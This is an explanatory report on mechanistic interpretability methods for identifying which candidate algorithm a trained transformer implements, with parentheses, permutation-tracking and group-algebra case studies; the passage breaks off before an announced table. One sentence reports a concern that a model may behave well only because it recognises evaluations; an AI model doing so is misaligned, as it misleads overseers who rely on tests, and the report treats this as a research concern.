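# How to determine which of several candidate algorithms a trained transformer implements

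## Why correct answers do not reveal the algorithm

A transformer is a kind of neural network used in most current language models, including ChatGPT and Claude. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights, which start out random. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's outputs are correct on a set of examples. It does not specify how the network must produce those outputs, and for many problems several procedures give the correct ones.

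Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the procedure a trained network uses. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the field as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. It contrasts this with behavioural evaluation, which treats the model as a black box and looks only at inputs and outputs. This report covers a narrower problem within the field. A researcher has a transformer that already solves some task and a short list of procedures that could explain its success, and wants to determine which of them, if any, the transformer carries out.

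### Task, function and algorithm

A *task* is the job that the training examples and scoring define. A *function* is the complete table that pairs every possible input with an output, and an *algorithm* is a series of steps that produces the entries of that table. More than one function can fit the same task, because the examples fill in only part of the table. Different algorithms can also compute the same function.

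Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, built a small case of the first kind. They trained transformers to label strings of parentheses True or False. Let $o(j)$ be the number of opening parentheses among the first $j$ symbols of a string, and $c(j)$ the number of closing ones. Two rules fit the training data:

- EQUAL-COUNT accepts a string of length $n$ if $o(n) = c(n)$. Order is irrelevant.
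- NESTED accepts it if $o(n) = c(n)$ and also $o(j) \ge c(j)$ at every position $j$, so that no parenthesis closes before it has opened.

The training set held 200,000 distinct strings of at most 40 parentheses. Half satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither. The researchers held out every string with equal counts in the wrong order, such as `))((`. These strings are *diagnostic inputs*, which are inputs on which at least two candidate algorithms give different outputs. A *candidate algorithm* is a fully specified procedure that could produce the model's behaviour. The table below also lists a third rule that nobody had planned for, FIRST-SYMBOL, which accepts any string that begins with an opening parenthesis.

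| String | In the training data? | EQUAL-COUNT | NESTED | FIRST-SYMBOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | this kind, yes | True | True | True |
| `((()` | this kind, yes | False | False | True |
| `)))(` | this kind, yes | False | False | False |
| `())(` | no | True | False | True |
| `))((` | no | True | False | False |

Li and colleagues trained 270 models, varying the number of layers, the number of attention heads, one training setting and the random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices). All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind as the training data, but this score did not reveal how differently they would treat 1,000 diagnostic strings. Sixty-six models accepted all of the diagnostic strings, as EQUAL-COUNT does. Twenty-eight rejected at least 90% of them, which is close to NESTED, but only three of the 270 models rejected them all.

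EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED are different functions, so a well-chosen string separates them. But two different algorithms for checking nesting can agree on every string. One keeps a running count from left to right and rejects the string if the count ever drops below zero or ends above it. Another repeatedly deletes adjacent pairs `()` and accepts the string if nothing remains. No test of final answers can tell these two apart. Any difference would have to show in the model's internal values, or in finer details of its output such as the margin by which the right answer outscores the others. Modular addition, the addition of whole numbers with wrap-around as on a clock face, is the best-known task where researchers have had to use such evidence.

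Below the algorithm is one more level, the weights. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, points out that many settings of the weights can implement the same function, so a close study of one network risks describing details that are particular to one training run. Two models with entirely different weights may therefore follow the same algorithm. Li and colleagues draw the distinction using the vision scientist David Marr's computational, algorithmic and implementational levels of analysis, which correspond roughly to function, algorithm and weights.

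### The parts of a transformer

A transformer's input is divided into units called *tokens*. In the parentheses models, each parenthesis is a token, and other tokens mark the start and end of the string. The model turns each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers (a vector) that it learned in training. In these models, each vector has 64 entries.

From then on every position in the input has its own running vector, and these running vectors together make up the *residual stream*. The model consists of layers, and each layer adds something to the stream. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream before layer $\ell$, then

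$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The first addition comes from the *attention heads*, which move information between positions. A head computes three vectors at each position: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It compares the query at position $t$ with the key at every position $t'$ in view, which in these models means position $t$ itself and the ones before it, and converts the results into weights that sum to one:

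$$A_{t,t'} = \text{softmax}_{t'}\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right),$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of these vectors. The head then averages the values with these weights, passes the average through a further matrix and adds the result to the stream at position $t$. The weights $A_{t,t'}$ form the head's attention pattern, which a researcher can simply plot.

The second addition comes from the *MLP layer* (multi-layer perceptron), which multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function such as setting negative numbers to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It works on each position separately, so it can use information from other positions only if an attention head has already brought that information over.

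After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the relevant position into *logits*, one unnormalised score for each possible output. The output with the highest logit is the model's answer. The parentheses models have two possible outputs, and their logits are computed from the vector at the end marker.

Every component adds to the residual stream, so the final vector is the sum of the embedding and all later contributions. Transformers also rescale the vectors at several points, and the sum is exact only after accounting for this. The additive structure makes it practical to remove or replace a single head's contribution and measure how the logits change.

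### Probes, ablations and patches

A *probe* is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, trained to read some quantity from a model's internal activations (the values the model computes on a given input). One could train a probe to read the running count $o(j) - c(j)$ from the residual stream at position $j$. If the probe succeeds, the information is present there, but the model may not use it.

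*Ablation* means removing a component or overwriting its output, for instance with zeros or an average, to test whether the behaviour depends on it. If accuracy falls sharply, the model relied on something the component supplied.

*Activation patching* replaces one internal activation with the one the model computed on another input, and measures how the output changes. A researcher might run the model on `(())` and on `))((`, copy one head's output from the second run into the first, and check whether the answer changes from True to False.

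A model can contain an attention pattern that fits an algorithm without using it to carry out that algorithm, as the parentheses models show. In some of them, a head's attention at the end marker depends on which positions break the nesting condition. Li and colleagues looked for such heads using only ordinary strings and found that they were a good sign of NESTED. Of the two- and three-layer models that had one, 96% rejected more than half of the diagnostic strings. The researchers then ablated the attention patterns by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly. Models with one variety of these heads got worse at rejecting the diagnostic strings, as expected, but models with another variety got better. The second variety was therefore working against the rule inside the model, even though its presence was correlated with the rule across models. The same ablation reduced accuracy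 on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, so a researcher who had measured nothing else would have concluded that the patterns hardly mattered. Li and colleagues infer that a negative ablation result is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism (the part of the model's computation that carries out an algorithm or one of its steps).

### The possible verdicts

The result is clearest when one candidate fits and its rivals fail. For the 66 models that accepted every diagnostic string, EQUAL-COUNT fits and at least one rival, NESTED, fails.

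A model can also be a *mixture* of two or more mechanisms, which contribute either on different inputs or together on the same input. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2023) reports networks that run several algorithms for modular addition in parallel. No single algorithm describes such a model, so it is more useful to measure how much each mechanism contributes and on which inputs.

Sometimes no candidate on the list fits. Eighteen of the parentheses models scored about 55% on the diagnostic strings, counting a rejection as correct. They classified individual strings in nearly the same way, following FIRST-SYMBOL, and scored 55% because about that share of the strings begin with a closing parenthesis, which the rule rejects. The score alone could not distinguish them from models that switch between the two candidate rules. FIRST-SYMBOL gets half of the negative training examples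 wrong, so these models must apply something else to ordinary strings. Adding it to the list therefore changes the verdict on them from "none" to "mixture". Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. Their hypothesis fits the fact that many one-layer models pass through a phase with the same score.

The remaining 158 models match none of these three profiles exactly. Li and colleagues describe rule-following as categorical, and their plots show clusters, but the counts are less clear-cut. Of the 90 two-layer models, 15 rejected at least 90% of the diagnostic strings and about 2% rejected fewer than 20%. Most fell between these extremes, so a trained model may not match one candidate cleanly.

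Finally, the tests may fail to separate the candidates. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes experiments on networks trained on simple true/false functions and small enough that researchers could enumerate every candidate explanation. Several different algorithms could each pass as a causal account of the same network. A researcher who gets this result has to report that the evidence fits more than one algorithm, which is different from finding that the network uses a mixture of them. Larger networks do not allow a complete enumeration, so a researcher may not notice that a second account would also have passed.

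Which algorithm a model implements matters mainly when future inputs differ from the test inputs, since otherwise test accuracy is enough to predict its performance. An EQUAL-COUNT model with 99% accuracy will approve the unbalanced string `))((` every time. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in sorting. Some models that were equally accurate at the training length failed on longer lists and on rare ones, such as runs of consecutive integers. Barez and colleagues extend the point to safety testing, where a model may behave well only because it has learned to recognise evaluations. They also warn that inspecting a model's internals takes a lot of time and resources, and recommend it as a complement to behavioural tests.

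### Algorithmic bias

So far each verdict has concerned one trained model. We can also ask which algorithms a training setup (data, architecture and optimiser) tends to produce. *Algorithmic bias* here means a setup's tendency to produce some candidate algorithms more often than others, not social unfairness. We can write it as a probability distribution, $P(\text{algorithm} \mid \text{setup})$, where the randomness comes from the seeds.

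A single model is only one draw from that distribution, so it provides little evidence of the distribution's shape. In Li and colleagues' experiment, changing only the initial weights or only the order of the data could move a model's score on the diagnostic strings by more than 90 percentage points. Across the population, however, the setup clearly affected which algorithms the models learned. No one-layer model learned NESTED. All 60 one-layer models trained with weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero, learned EQUAL-COUNT, while 18 of the 30 trained without it followed FIRST-SYMBOL on the diagnostic strings. The number of attention heads per layer made no significant difference.

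The data can shift the bias even when every example is neutral between the candidates. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained 100 models on the original parentheses data and 100 on each of two enriched versions. The first version added strings that nest properly except for two surplus closing parentheses at the end. The second added strings with nearly equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. NESTED and EQUAL-COUNT both reject all of these additions. Models trained on the original data rejected 31.0% of the diagnostic strings on average. With the first enrichment the average fell to 0.4%, and all 100 models converged to EQUAL-COUNT. With the second it rose to 49.7%. These averages are not the shares of models that learned NESTED, because a model that follows neither rule cleanly contributes a fraction. The diversity of the data can matter too. *Distinct mechanisms underlying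 in-context learning in transformers* (2026) distinguishes four algorithms that a transformer may use to predict the next item of a random sequence, and two thresholds of data diversity. Above the lower threshold, one of the more general algorithms appears at some point during training, and above the higher threshold it stays.

A claim about bias therefore depends on identifying the algorithm in each of many models, so a researcher needs a reliable way to do this for a single model first. The researcher starts by describing the candidates precisely enough that each one predicts a *signature*, the pattern of measurements to expect from a given test. The next step is to run the model on diagnostic inputs and compare its outputs with those of *reference predictors*, which are the candidates run as ordinary code. If the outputs can't distinguish the candidates, the researcher intervenes on the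 model's internal values. Modular addition illustrates all these steps, though researchers dispute whether its two most famous candidates are different algorithms. If a model runs several mechanisms, the researcher also has to measure how much each one contributes. Training hundreds of models and counting how many use each algorithm makes sense only after these steps.

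## Writing down the candidates and what each one predicts

A researcher can only identify an algorithm that is on the list of candidates. If the true one is missing, the researcher can at best rule out every candidate, and may instead misread the results and pick whichever one fits best. Writing the list therefore deserves as much thought as designing the experiments.

### Where candidates come from

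Many candidates come from proofs that a transformer of some depth can solve a task, since these proofs often include an explicit construction. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) describes two constructions by Liu and colleagues (2022) for machines that update a finite state one input at a time. One works for every such machine and needs a number of layers that grows as the logarithm of the input length. The other needs only a constant number of layers, but the layers must be wider, and it works only if the machine's algebra is "solvable", which roughly means that it breaks down into commutative pieces. Both proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them.

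Textbooks are another source of candidates. The two procedures for checking nested parentheses are standard programming exercises. For tasks that involve chance, the candidates are statistical estimators. A model could guess the next item of a random sequence from how often each item has occurred so far, or from how often each item has followed the current one. Researchers also borrow from psychology. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) considers a candidate called Global State Update, which is based on an analogy with theories of mental simulation in human readers. Under this candidate, a language model re-encodes the whole situation after every change.

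The remaining source of candidates is the model's own errors. FIRST-SYMBOL, the unplanned rule in the parentheses experiment, was found this way. Such a candidate is chosen to fit the errors that suggested it, so it needs to be tested on some other measurement.

### How much detail a candidate needs

A candidate needs enough detail to predict the result of every measurement the researcher plans to make, and at least one of those predictions has to differ from its rivals'. Sometimes a rough description is enough. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave pretrained language models short texts about objects in seven boxes, with instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1", and then asked what one box contained. They wrote down two hypotheses:

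- The model updates a record of all the boxes as it reads. A probe on the last token should then be able to read the location of any object.
- The model gathers information only once the question names a box. A probe should then be able to read what is in that box, but not where everything else is.

In CodeLlama-13B, probes for the location of any mentioned object stayed below 30% accuracy (chance is about 12%), while probes for the contents of the queried box came close to 90% (chance is 50%). This favours the second hypothesis, which the researchers could test without specifying any layers.

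They did have to mention layers for their next pair of hypotheses. If the model applied the changes to the queried box one after another, the box's earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers than its final contents. If the model processed all the changes in parallel, the earlier contents should be readable in about the same layers as the final contents, but less accurately. The probe results matched the parallel prediction.

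A candidate can also be too detailed. A description that names particular attention heads will probably fail on a model trained from a different seed, even if both models follow the same algorithm. It is better to leave open any detail that the planned measurements can't settle, and to state that it is open, because each open detail lets the candidate fit more results.

### The task: composing permutations

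Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, wrote down four candidates and derived a signature for each before comparing them with trained models. (This Li is Belinda Li, and the study is separate from the parentheses experiment by Li, Kaufmann and colleagues.)

Their task is to follow a row of objects through a series of rearrangements. Each rearrangement, or *action*, is a permutation. The model reads actions $a_0, a_1, \dots, a_t$ and must output the *state* at every position, which is the combined effect of all actions so far:

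$$s_t = a_0 a_1 \cdots a_t,$$

applied from left to right. The set of all permutations of three objects is called $S_3$ and has 6 members. For five objects it is $S_5$, with 120.

Three objects start in the order ABC. Swapping positions 2 and 3 gives ACB, moving the last object to the front gives BAC, and swapping positions 1 and 2 gives ABC again, so the state after these three actions is "no change". The order of the actions matters in general, so a model can't work out the state just by counting how often each action occurs.

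It can, however, find the *parity* of the state by counting. A permutation is even or odd according to the number of two-object swaps needed to produce it, and the parity of a state is the sum of the parities of its actions, modulo 2. Two of the three actions above are single swaps, so they are odd. Moving the last object to the front takes two swaps, so it is even. The total is even, as it must be for "no change". Knowing the parity halves the number of possible states, from 6 to 3 in $S_3$ and from 120 to 60 in $S_5$.

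### Four candidate algorithms

Information in a transformer can move between positions only as it passes from one layer to the next, so the candidates differ in how many layers they need. For eight actions, $a_0$ to $a_7$, we can compare the candidates by counting the layers until position 7 holds the final state.

The *sequential* algorithm composes one action at a time. Position $t$ holds its own action $a_t$ until layer $t$, when it reads the finished state $s_{t-1}$ from its left-hand neighbour, composes it with $a_t$, and keeps the result from then on. Position $t$ is therefore finished after layer $t$, so eight actions, at positions 0 to 7, take seven layers.

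The *parallel* algorithm takes a fixed number of layers regardless of length. For $S_3$ it rests on an algebraic shortcut. Any rearrangement of three objects is a rotation by $k = 0$, 1 or 2 places, followed ($e = 1$) or not ($e = 0$) by one fixed swap. A swap reverses the direction of every rotation after it, so the whole sequence reduces to two sums:

$$E = \sum_i e_i \bmod 2, \qquad K = \sum_i (-1)^{e_0 + \dots + e_{i-1}}\, k_i \bmod 3.$$

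$E$ is the parity and $K$ is the net rotation. If the fixed swap exchanges positions 2 and 3, the three actions in the example have $(k, e)$ equal to $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(2,1)$. Then $E = 2 \bmod 2 = 0$ and $K = 0 - 1 - 2 = -3$, which is 0 modulo 3, so the objects end where they began. Neither sum requires composing the actions one by one.

$S_5$ is not solvable and has no such decomposition. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) explains that a fixed-depth transformer with limited numerical precision therefore cannot track $S_5$ over arbitrarily long inputs, assuming the standard complexity-theory conjecture that the circuit classes $TC^0$ and $NC^1$ differ. This result doesn't rule out a shortcut for sequences of, say, 100 actions, but it leaves no general construction to add to the list of candidates.

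The *associative* algorithm, which computer scientists call an associative scan, composes neighbouring groups of actions. Since $a_0a_1a_2a_3 = (a_0a_1)(a_2a_3)$, a model can compute the two halves separately as long as it combines them in order. At layer $l$, each position fetches the product held $2^{l-1}$ positions to its left and composes it with its own. Position 7 holds $a_6a_7$ after one layer, $a_4a_5a_6a_7$ after two, and all eight actions after three.

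The *parity-associative* algorithm splits the state into its parity and a "parity complement", which is whatever else is needed to identify the state. The model first computes the parity of every state by counting odd actions, which takes a fixed number of layers. It then builds the complement with the associative algorithm's doubling scheme, which takes another three layers for eight actions. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open how the model combines two complements, because different training runs seem to do it differently.

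Counting layers can eliminate a candidate before anyone looks inside a model. The sequential algorithm would need 99 layers to compose 100 actions, while the associative algorithm would need seven. The main model in the study, Pythia-160M, has 12 layers, so under the sequential algorithm it could get only the first 13 states right. However, a looser version that composed nine actions per layer could still handle all 100 actions in 12 layers, and ruling it out requires measuring the model's internal values.

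### Deriving the signatures

Li, Guo and Andreas used a form of activation patching called *prefix patching*. They ran the model on a "clean" sequence and on a "corrupted" one that differed only in the first action. Then they reran the corrupted sequence, but at one chosen layer they overwrote the activations at every position up to $t$ with those from the clean run. They scored the effect on the final answer with the normalised logit difference,

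$$\text{NLD} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

where $D$ is the log probability of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted answer. A score of 1 means that the patch fully restored the clean answer, and 0 means that it had no effect.

The result depends on where the information about the first action is at each layer, counting only copies that the last position will still use. In the sequential algorithm, this information moves one position to the right per layer. After layer 3 it is in $s_3$ at position 3, so patching only positions 0 to 2 no longer restores the clean answer. In the associative algorithm, it is at position 0 before any layer has run, then at positions 1, 3 and 7 after layers 1, 2 and 3, so the shortest prefix that restores the clean answer is 1, 2, 4 and then 8 positions long. In the parallel algorithm, patching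 the first position alone restores the clean answer until the computation finishes. After that, only a patch that includes the last position has any effect.

For the parity-associative algorithm, the prediction depends on whether the first actions of the clean and corrupted sequences have the same parity. If they do, all the parities in the two runs agree, so patching only needs to restore the complement, and the pattern is the associative one. If the first actions differ in parity, the last position holds the wrong parity once the model has computed the parities, and patching earlier positions from then on can repair the complement but not the parity. Averaging over both kinds of sequence pairs gives a region in the middle layers where patches restore roughly half the effect.

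A *state probe* at layer $l$ tests whether $s_t$ can be read from position $t$, and a *parity probe* tests whether only the parity of $s_t$ can be read. With eight actions, the sequential algorithm has 1, 2, 3 and 4 of the eight states ready after 0, 1, 2 and 3 layers, while the associative algorithm has 1, 2, 4 and 8. These counts are the same up to layer 1, so very short sequences would not distinguish the two algorithms.

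| Candidate | Layers for eight actions | Shortest prefix that restores the clean answer | State probe | Parity probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 7 | One position longer with each layer | Rises in a straight line with depth | Rises with the state probe, or stays at chance |
| Parallel ($S_3$ only) | A fixed number, whatever the length | First position alone until the computation finishes, then the whole sequence | Reaches 100% after the fixed number of layers | Reaches 100% after the fixed number of layers |
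| Associative | 3 | Doubles with each layer | Rises exponentially with depth | Rises with the state probe, or stays at chance |
| Parity-associative | A fixed number for the parity, then 3 | Same parity: doubles with each layer. Different parity: the whole sequence, once the model has computed the parity | Rises exponentially with depth | Reaches 100% after a fixed number of layers |

No single type of probe distinguishes all four candidates. State probes alone cannot distinguish the associative algorithm from the parity-associative one, and parity probes alone may not distinguish the parity-associative algorithm from the parallel one.

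Two cells in the parity column allow two outcomes, because a model can hold a complete state in a form from which a linear probe can't read the parity. *PermuFormer* (2026), a study of transformers trained on permutations, reports a similar effect. Linear probes could read the number of out-of-order pairs in a permutation from the model's initial representation of the prompt, but they couldn't read the parity, which is whether that number is even or odd. So an early rise in the parity probe's accuracy is good evidence that the model has computed the parity, but flat accuracy is only weak evidence that it hasn't.

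### What the trained models showed

Li, Guo and Andreas generated one million distinct sequences of 100 actions for each of $S_3$ and $S_5$, using 90% for training and the rest for analysis. They trained language models from two openly available families, Pythia and GPT-2, to predict the state after every action. Some of the models started from weights pretrained on ordinary text, and others from random weights.

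The patching results fell into two clusters, one matching the associative signature and the other the parity-associative one. Two runs could fall into different clusters even when they differed only in the order of the training data. The researchers found no evidence of the sequential or parallel algorithm, although the parallel one was available for $S_3$. When they separated the patching pairs by parity, the associative models gave the doubling pattern for both same-parity and opposite-parity pairs. The parity-associative models gave it for same-parity pairs but gave something close to the parallel pattern for opposite-parity pairs. This parity-associative prediction is the most specific in the table, and I expect few accidental matches to it.

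Every model with an associative probing signature also had an associative patching signature, and the same held for the parity-associative models. In the parity-associative $S_3$ models, the probability that a probe gave to the correct state reached about one third at around the second layer. This is the expected value for a model that has only the parity, since three of the six states share each parity. The signatures were also stable when Li, Guo and Andreas retrained their probes on ten different subsets of the $S_3$ data, with the standard deviation of the accuracy staying below 0.001.

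The attention patterns fit too. The early layers of the parity-associative models contain *parity heads*, which attend mostly to odd actions. The researchers scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it paid significantly more attention to odd actions than to even ones. The highest-scoring head in the parity-associative model reached 90.1% on $S_3$ and 83.6% on $S_5$, while no head in the associative models scored above 6%. These scores measure where the heads attend, which is weaker evidence than an intervention, as the results on the parentheses models showed.

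Accuracy on longer sequences distinguished the two types of model without access to internal values. For each model, the researchers found the sequence length at which accuracy fell below 98%, separately for the full state and its parity. In the associative models, the two lengths matched. In the parity-associative models, the parity stayed correct at lengths where the state was wrong, so the parity count generalised to longer sequences than the procedure for the complement did. The associative models also tended to generalise better to long sequences overall.

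Early in training, associative models improve on state and parity together, whereas parity-associative models learn the parity over the full 100 actions before they learn the states. The researchers therefore classified many models by their accuracy at each sequence length after 10,000 training steps. The proportions below are based on this shortcut, not on a full set of patches and probes for every model.

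### What shifted the proportions

Architecture and initial weights most influenced which algorithm a model learned, and model size had little influence. Li, Guo and Andreas then tried to steer the outcome by training models on a different task first. In one version, the models learned to predict the next symbol in documents made of $S_3$ permutations, with each document drawn from a few "topics" that favour certain permutations. In another, the models learned to predict only the parity of a sequence.

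| Training before the permutation task | GPT-2 | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| None | Roughly even split | Mostly parity-associative |
| Ordinary text | Roughly even split | Mostly associative |
| Documents with topics | Always associative | Always associative |
| Predicting parity | Parity-associative | Parity-associative |

Parity training also switched Pythia models pretrained on ordinary text away from the associative algorithm, which they otherwise tended to learn. As a control, training on documents of random permutations did not change the proportions of models that learned each algorithm, so extra exposure to the symbols can't explain the effect. Starting with short sequences had no obvious effect either. Of five GPT-2 runs, two learned the associative algorithm and three learned the parity-associative one. The proportions are rough because each configuration had at most 12 data orders,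 and estimating them properly takes many more seeds.

It is unclear how far these tendencies extend beyond symbolic sequences. When Li, Guo and Andreas rewrote the $S_3$ task as English instructions, such as "Swap positions 2 and 3", the pretrained Pythia model had the parity-associative signature and the one trained from scratch looked associative. This reverses the tendency in the table, though one model of each kind is weak evidence. In the box experiments, Tang and colleagues found no step-by-step build-up across layers. They suspect that models have less need to represent the intermediate states when the objects and boxes have explicit names.

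### Why a matching signature is not proof

Li, Guo and Andreas describe their signatures as "necessary, but not sufficient". If a model follows the associative algorithm, its patching and probing results must match that algorithm's signature. But an algorithm that nobody listed as a candidate could produce the same results. A mismatch can therefore rule out a candidate as specified, but a match doesn't prove that the model implements it.

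For instance, the doubling pattern shows how far information has travelled by each layer, but not that position 7 holds exactly the product $a_4a_5a_6a_7$ after layer 2, or that the model multiplies permutations by a general rule. The model could have memorised many of the combinations, and the researchers suspect something similar for the parity complement. Interchange interventions can test such claims more directly, since they swap in a value that should represent a particular product and check whether the model gives the exact answer that product implies.

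Summaries can easily omit this caveat. MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* quotes Belinda Li as saying that transformers "perform simulation by associative scan". The paper more carefully describes its evidence as "consistent with" the two algorithms.

### When the right candidate is missing

As far as Li, Guo and Andreas knew, the parity-associative algorithm was the only one of the four candidates without a precedent in earlier work. If they had left it out, the state probes of the parity-associative models would still have risen exponentially, and a researcher who relied on them would have classified every model as associative. The parity probes would have pointed to the parallel algorithm instead, at least for $S_3$. Someone who saw both results might have reported a mixture of the two algorithms and attributed the half-restored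 region in the patching plots to noise. None of these conclusions would have explained why the parity survives on longer sequences after the state has failed.

Adding parity did not complete the list of candidates. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained small transformers on many other sets of permutations and similar operations. Their models typically tracked the exact state only for a short stretch at the start. After that, they still identified a class of possible states but guessed almost evenly among its members. Parity is one way of dividing states into classes, and it correctly predicts the accuracy in some cases (about 1/3 for $S_3$ and 1/60 for $S_5$).

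Tracking parity doesn't help with $A_4$, the twelve even permutations of four objects, because every state has the same parity. A model that tracked only parity would have to guess among all twelve states and would be right about 8% of the time. The transformer that Zhang and Li examined was right 24.98% of the time. It had sorted the states into three classes of four, and it picked the correct class 99.96% of the time. An accuracy that settles near a simple fraction such as 1/4 is a hint that a model is tracking classes that are not yet on the list of candidates.

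Zhang and Li also recovered such classes without naming them in advance. They grouped the states for which a model gave similar average outputs, then checked whether the groups matched a division the algebra allows. In nine sets of operations, the transformers' groups matched the finest division a model can work out without knowing the order of the actions. Shuffling the earlier actions also changed the outputs very little, which fits a procedure based on counting.

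But one of their models, trained on $S_4$ with a different recipe, tracked which of six classes, each containing four states, the current state belonged to. The class depends on the order of the inputs, so counting alone can't explain how the model tracks it. The classes specify which function the model computes on these longer sequences, but a researcher would still have to write down candidate algorithms for computing it.

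## Building test inputs on which the candidates disagree

Testing a model with diagnostic inputs requires only its answers, not the access to its activations that patching and probing need. Such inputs are hard to find because the candidates all fit the training data and therefore agree on most inputs.

### From candidates to a test set

The researcher writes each candidate as a short program and runs them all on the same large pool of inputs. For a small task, the pool can contain every possible input. For example, EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED disagree on four of the 16 strings of four parentheses: `())(`, `)(()`, `)()(` and `))((`. If there are too many inputs to enumerate, the researcher samples them at random, or constructs them by hand when disagreements are rare. One procedure that transformers learn for sorting fails on runs of consecutive integers, which a random sample of lists would rarely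 contain.

The four strings are a poor test on their own because EQUAL-COUNT accepts all of them and NESTED rejects all of them, so a model that rejects anything unfamiliar would appear to implement NESTED. Any other strings on which the two rules disagree would have the same problem, since every string that NESTED accepts also has equal counts. The researcher therefore adds equally unfamiliar control inputs that both rules accept, such as correctly nested strings that are deeper than any in the training data. Length, first symbol and other surface features also need balancing, which is harder in designs that vary several properties at once.

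A model could also classify some inputs correctly with a shortcut that neither candidate uses. Three of the four strings begin with a closing parenthesis, so a model could reject them from the first symbol alone. The researcher can remove such inputs, or add the shortcut to the candidates as FIRST-SYMBOL and keep strings that begin with either parenthesis. No single string can separate three rules when there are only two possible answers, but a pair can. FIRST-SYMBOL accepts `())(` and rejects `))((`, while each of the other two rules gives the same answer for both strings.

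Finally, an input can be so unusual that the model would fail on it whichever algorithm it had learned. Even if the rules give different answers for a string of 4,000 parentheses, a model trained on strings of at most 40 symbols may answer arbitrarily at that length. Controls can reveal this problem too. If the model fails on equally long strings where all the candidates agree, its answers to the long diagnostic strings are not evidence for any candidate.

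The scoring also affects what a failure means. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) describes two-layer transformers trained to decide which nodes of a graph are connected. They were almost perfect on new random graphs of 20 nodes, but scored nearly zero on graphs made of two separate chains or two separate, fully linked clusters, and adding layers didn't help. These failures rule out an algorithm that works on every graph, but they don't identify the heuristic the models use instead, because one wrong pair of nodes makes the whole graph count as a failure. Identifying the heuristic requires predicting which pairs each candidate gets wrong.

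### How many diagnostic inputs are enough

Surprisingly few inputs can separate two candidates. Suppose that candidate A gives a certain answer to a diagnostic input with probability 0.95, and candidate B gives it with probability 0.05. The remaining 5% allows for slips, since even a model that follows A will not follow it perfectly. If the model gives that answer, the evidence favours A by a *likelihood ratio* of 0.95/0.05 = 19. For several inputs, the ratios multiply:

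$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{answers})}{P(B \mid \text{answers})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \prod_i \frac{P(\text{answer}_i \mid A)}{P(\text{answer}_i \mid B)}.$$

If the researcher starts with no preference between A and B, two such answers give odds of $19^2 = 361$ to 1. Inputs on which the candidates agree have a ratio of 1, so adding more of them doesn't change the odds.

Searching for disagreements is useful because random sampling may find few of them. If candidates A and B disagree on 2% of random inputs, a sample of 100 contains two diagnostic inputs on average, but has only a 60% chance of containing at least two. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 236 inputs.

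The calculation assumes that slips on different inputs are independent. Two inputs that differ by one word may trigger the same slip, so together they may count as little more than one. More importantly, the odds compare A only with B. Suppose the model gives A's answer on 55 of 100 diagnostic inputs and B's on the other 45. The odds are then $19^{10}$, or about six trillion to one, in favour of A. But A fits badly, because a model implementing it would give A's answer on about 95 of the inputs. A split like this suggests that the model uses a mixture of algorithms or one that isn't among the candidates. The researcher can only notice this by comparing each candidate's predicted score with the model's actual score.

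### A task with five candidates

*In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) studies a task on which several candidate algorithms usually apply at once. The model reads a list of facts such as `ab=c` and has to complete the last one. Each fact gives the product of two elements of a *group*, such as the rotations and reflections of a square. A group is a set with an associative operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set. It contains an *identity* element, which leaves every element it is combined with unchanged, and an inverse for each element.

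The letters stand for different elements in every sequence, so the model can't memorise a multiplication table. The main model had four layers with eight attention heads each, and was trained on sequences of 200 facts written with 16 letters. Some groups were cyclic, meaning they work like modular addition. Others were dihedral, meaning they consist of the symmetries of a polygon, and the order of the two elements can matter in these groups.

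Consider this sequence from the paper, where the correct answer is `p`:

`kb=i, dc=c, cl=p, jp=l, dp=p, en=e, bb=n, pj=l, dp=`

The model could complete `dp=` by copying the answer from the earlier fact `dp=p`, or by inferring from `dc=c` that `d` is an identity element. Both procedures give `p`, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. Deleting `dp=p` would rule out copying, but the model could still get the answer without the identity rule by applying associativity to `dc=c` and `cl=p`: $dp = d(cl) = (dc)l = cl = p$.

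Todd and colleagues built five sets of sequences, one for each candidate, by controlling which facts appeared. One candidate, *cancellation*, relies on the rule that multiplying one element by two different elements always gives different results. Given `aa=b` and `ac=a`, the product `ab` can be neither `b` nor `a`, so if the group's known letters are `a`, `b` and `c`, the answer is `c`. Another, *associativity*, chains facts together. If `gh=y`, `xg=f` and `fh=z`, then $xy = x(gh) = (xg)h = fh = z$.

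The table shows what each set contained for a query `xy=` and how accurately the model answered. The last four sets excluded exact duplicates of the query's fact, and the last three also excluded its reversal.

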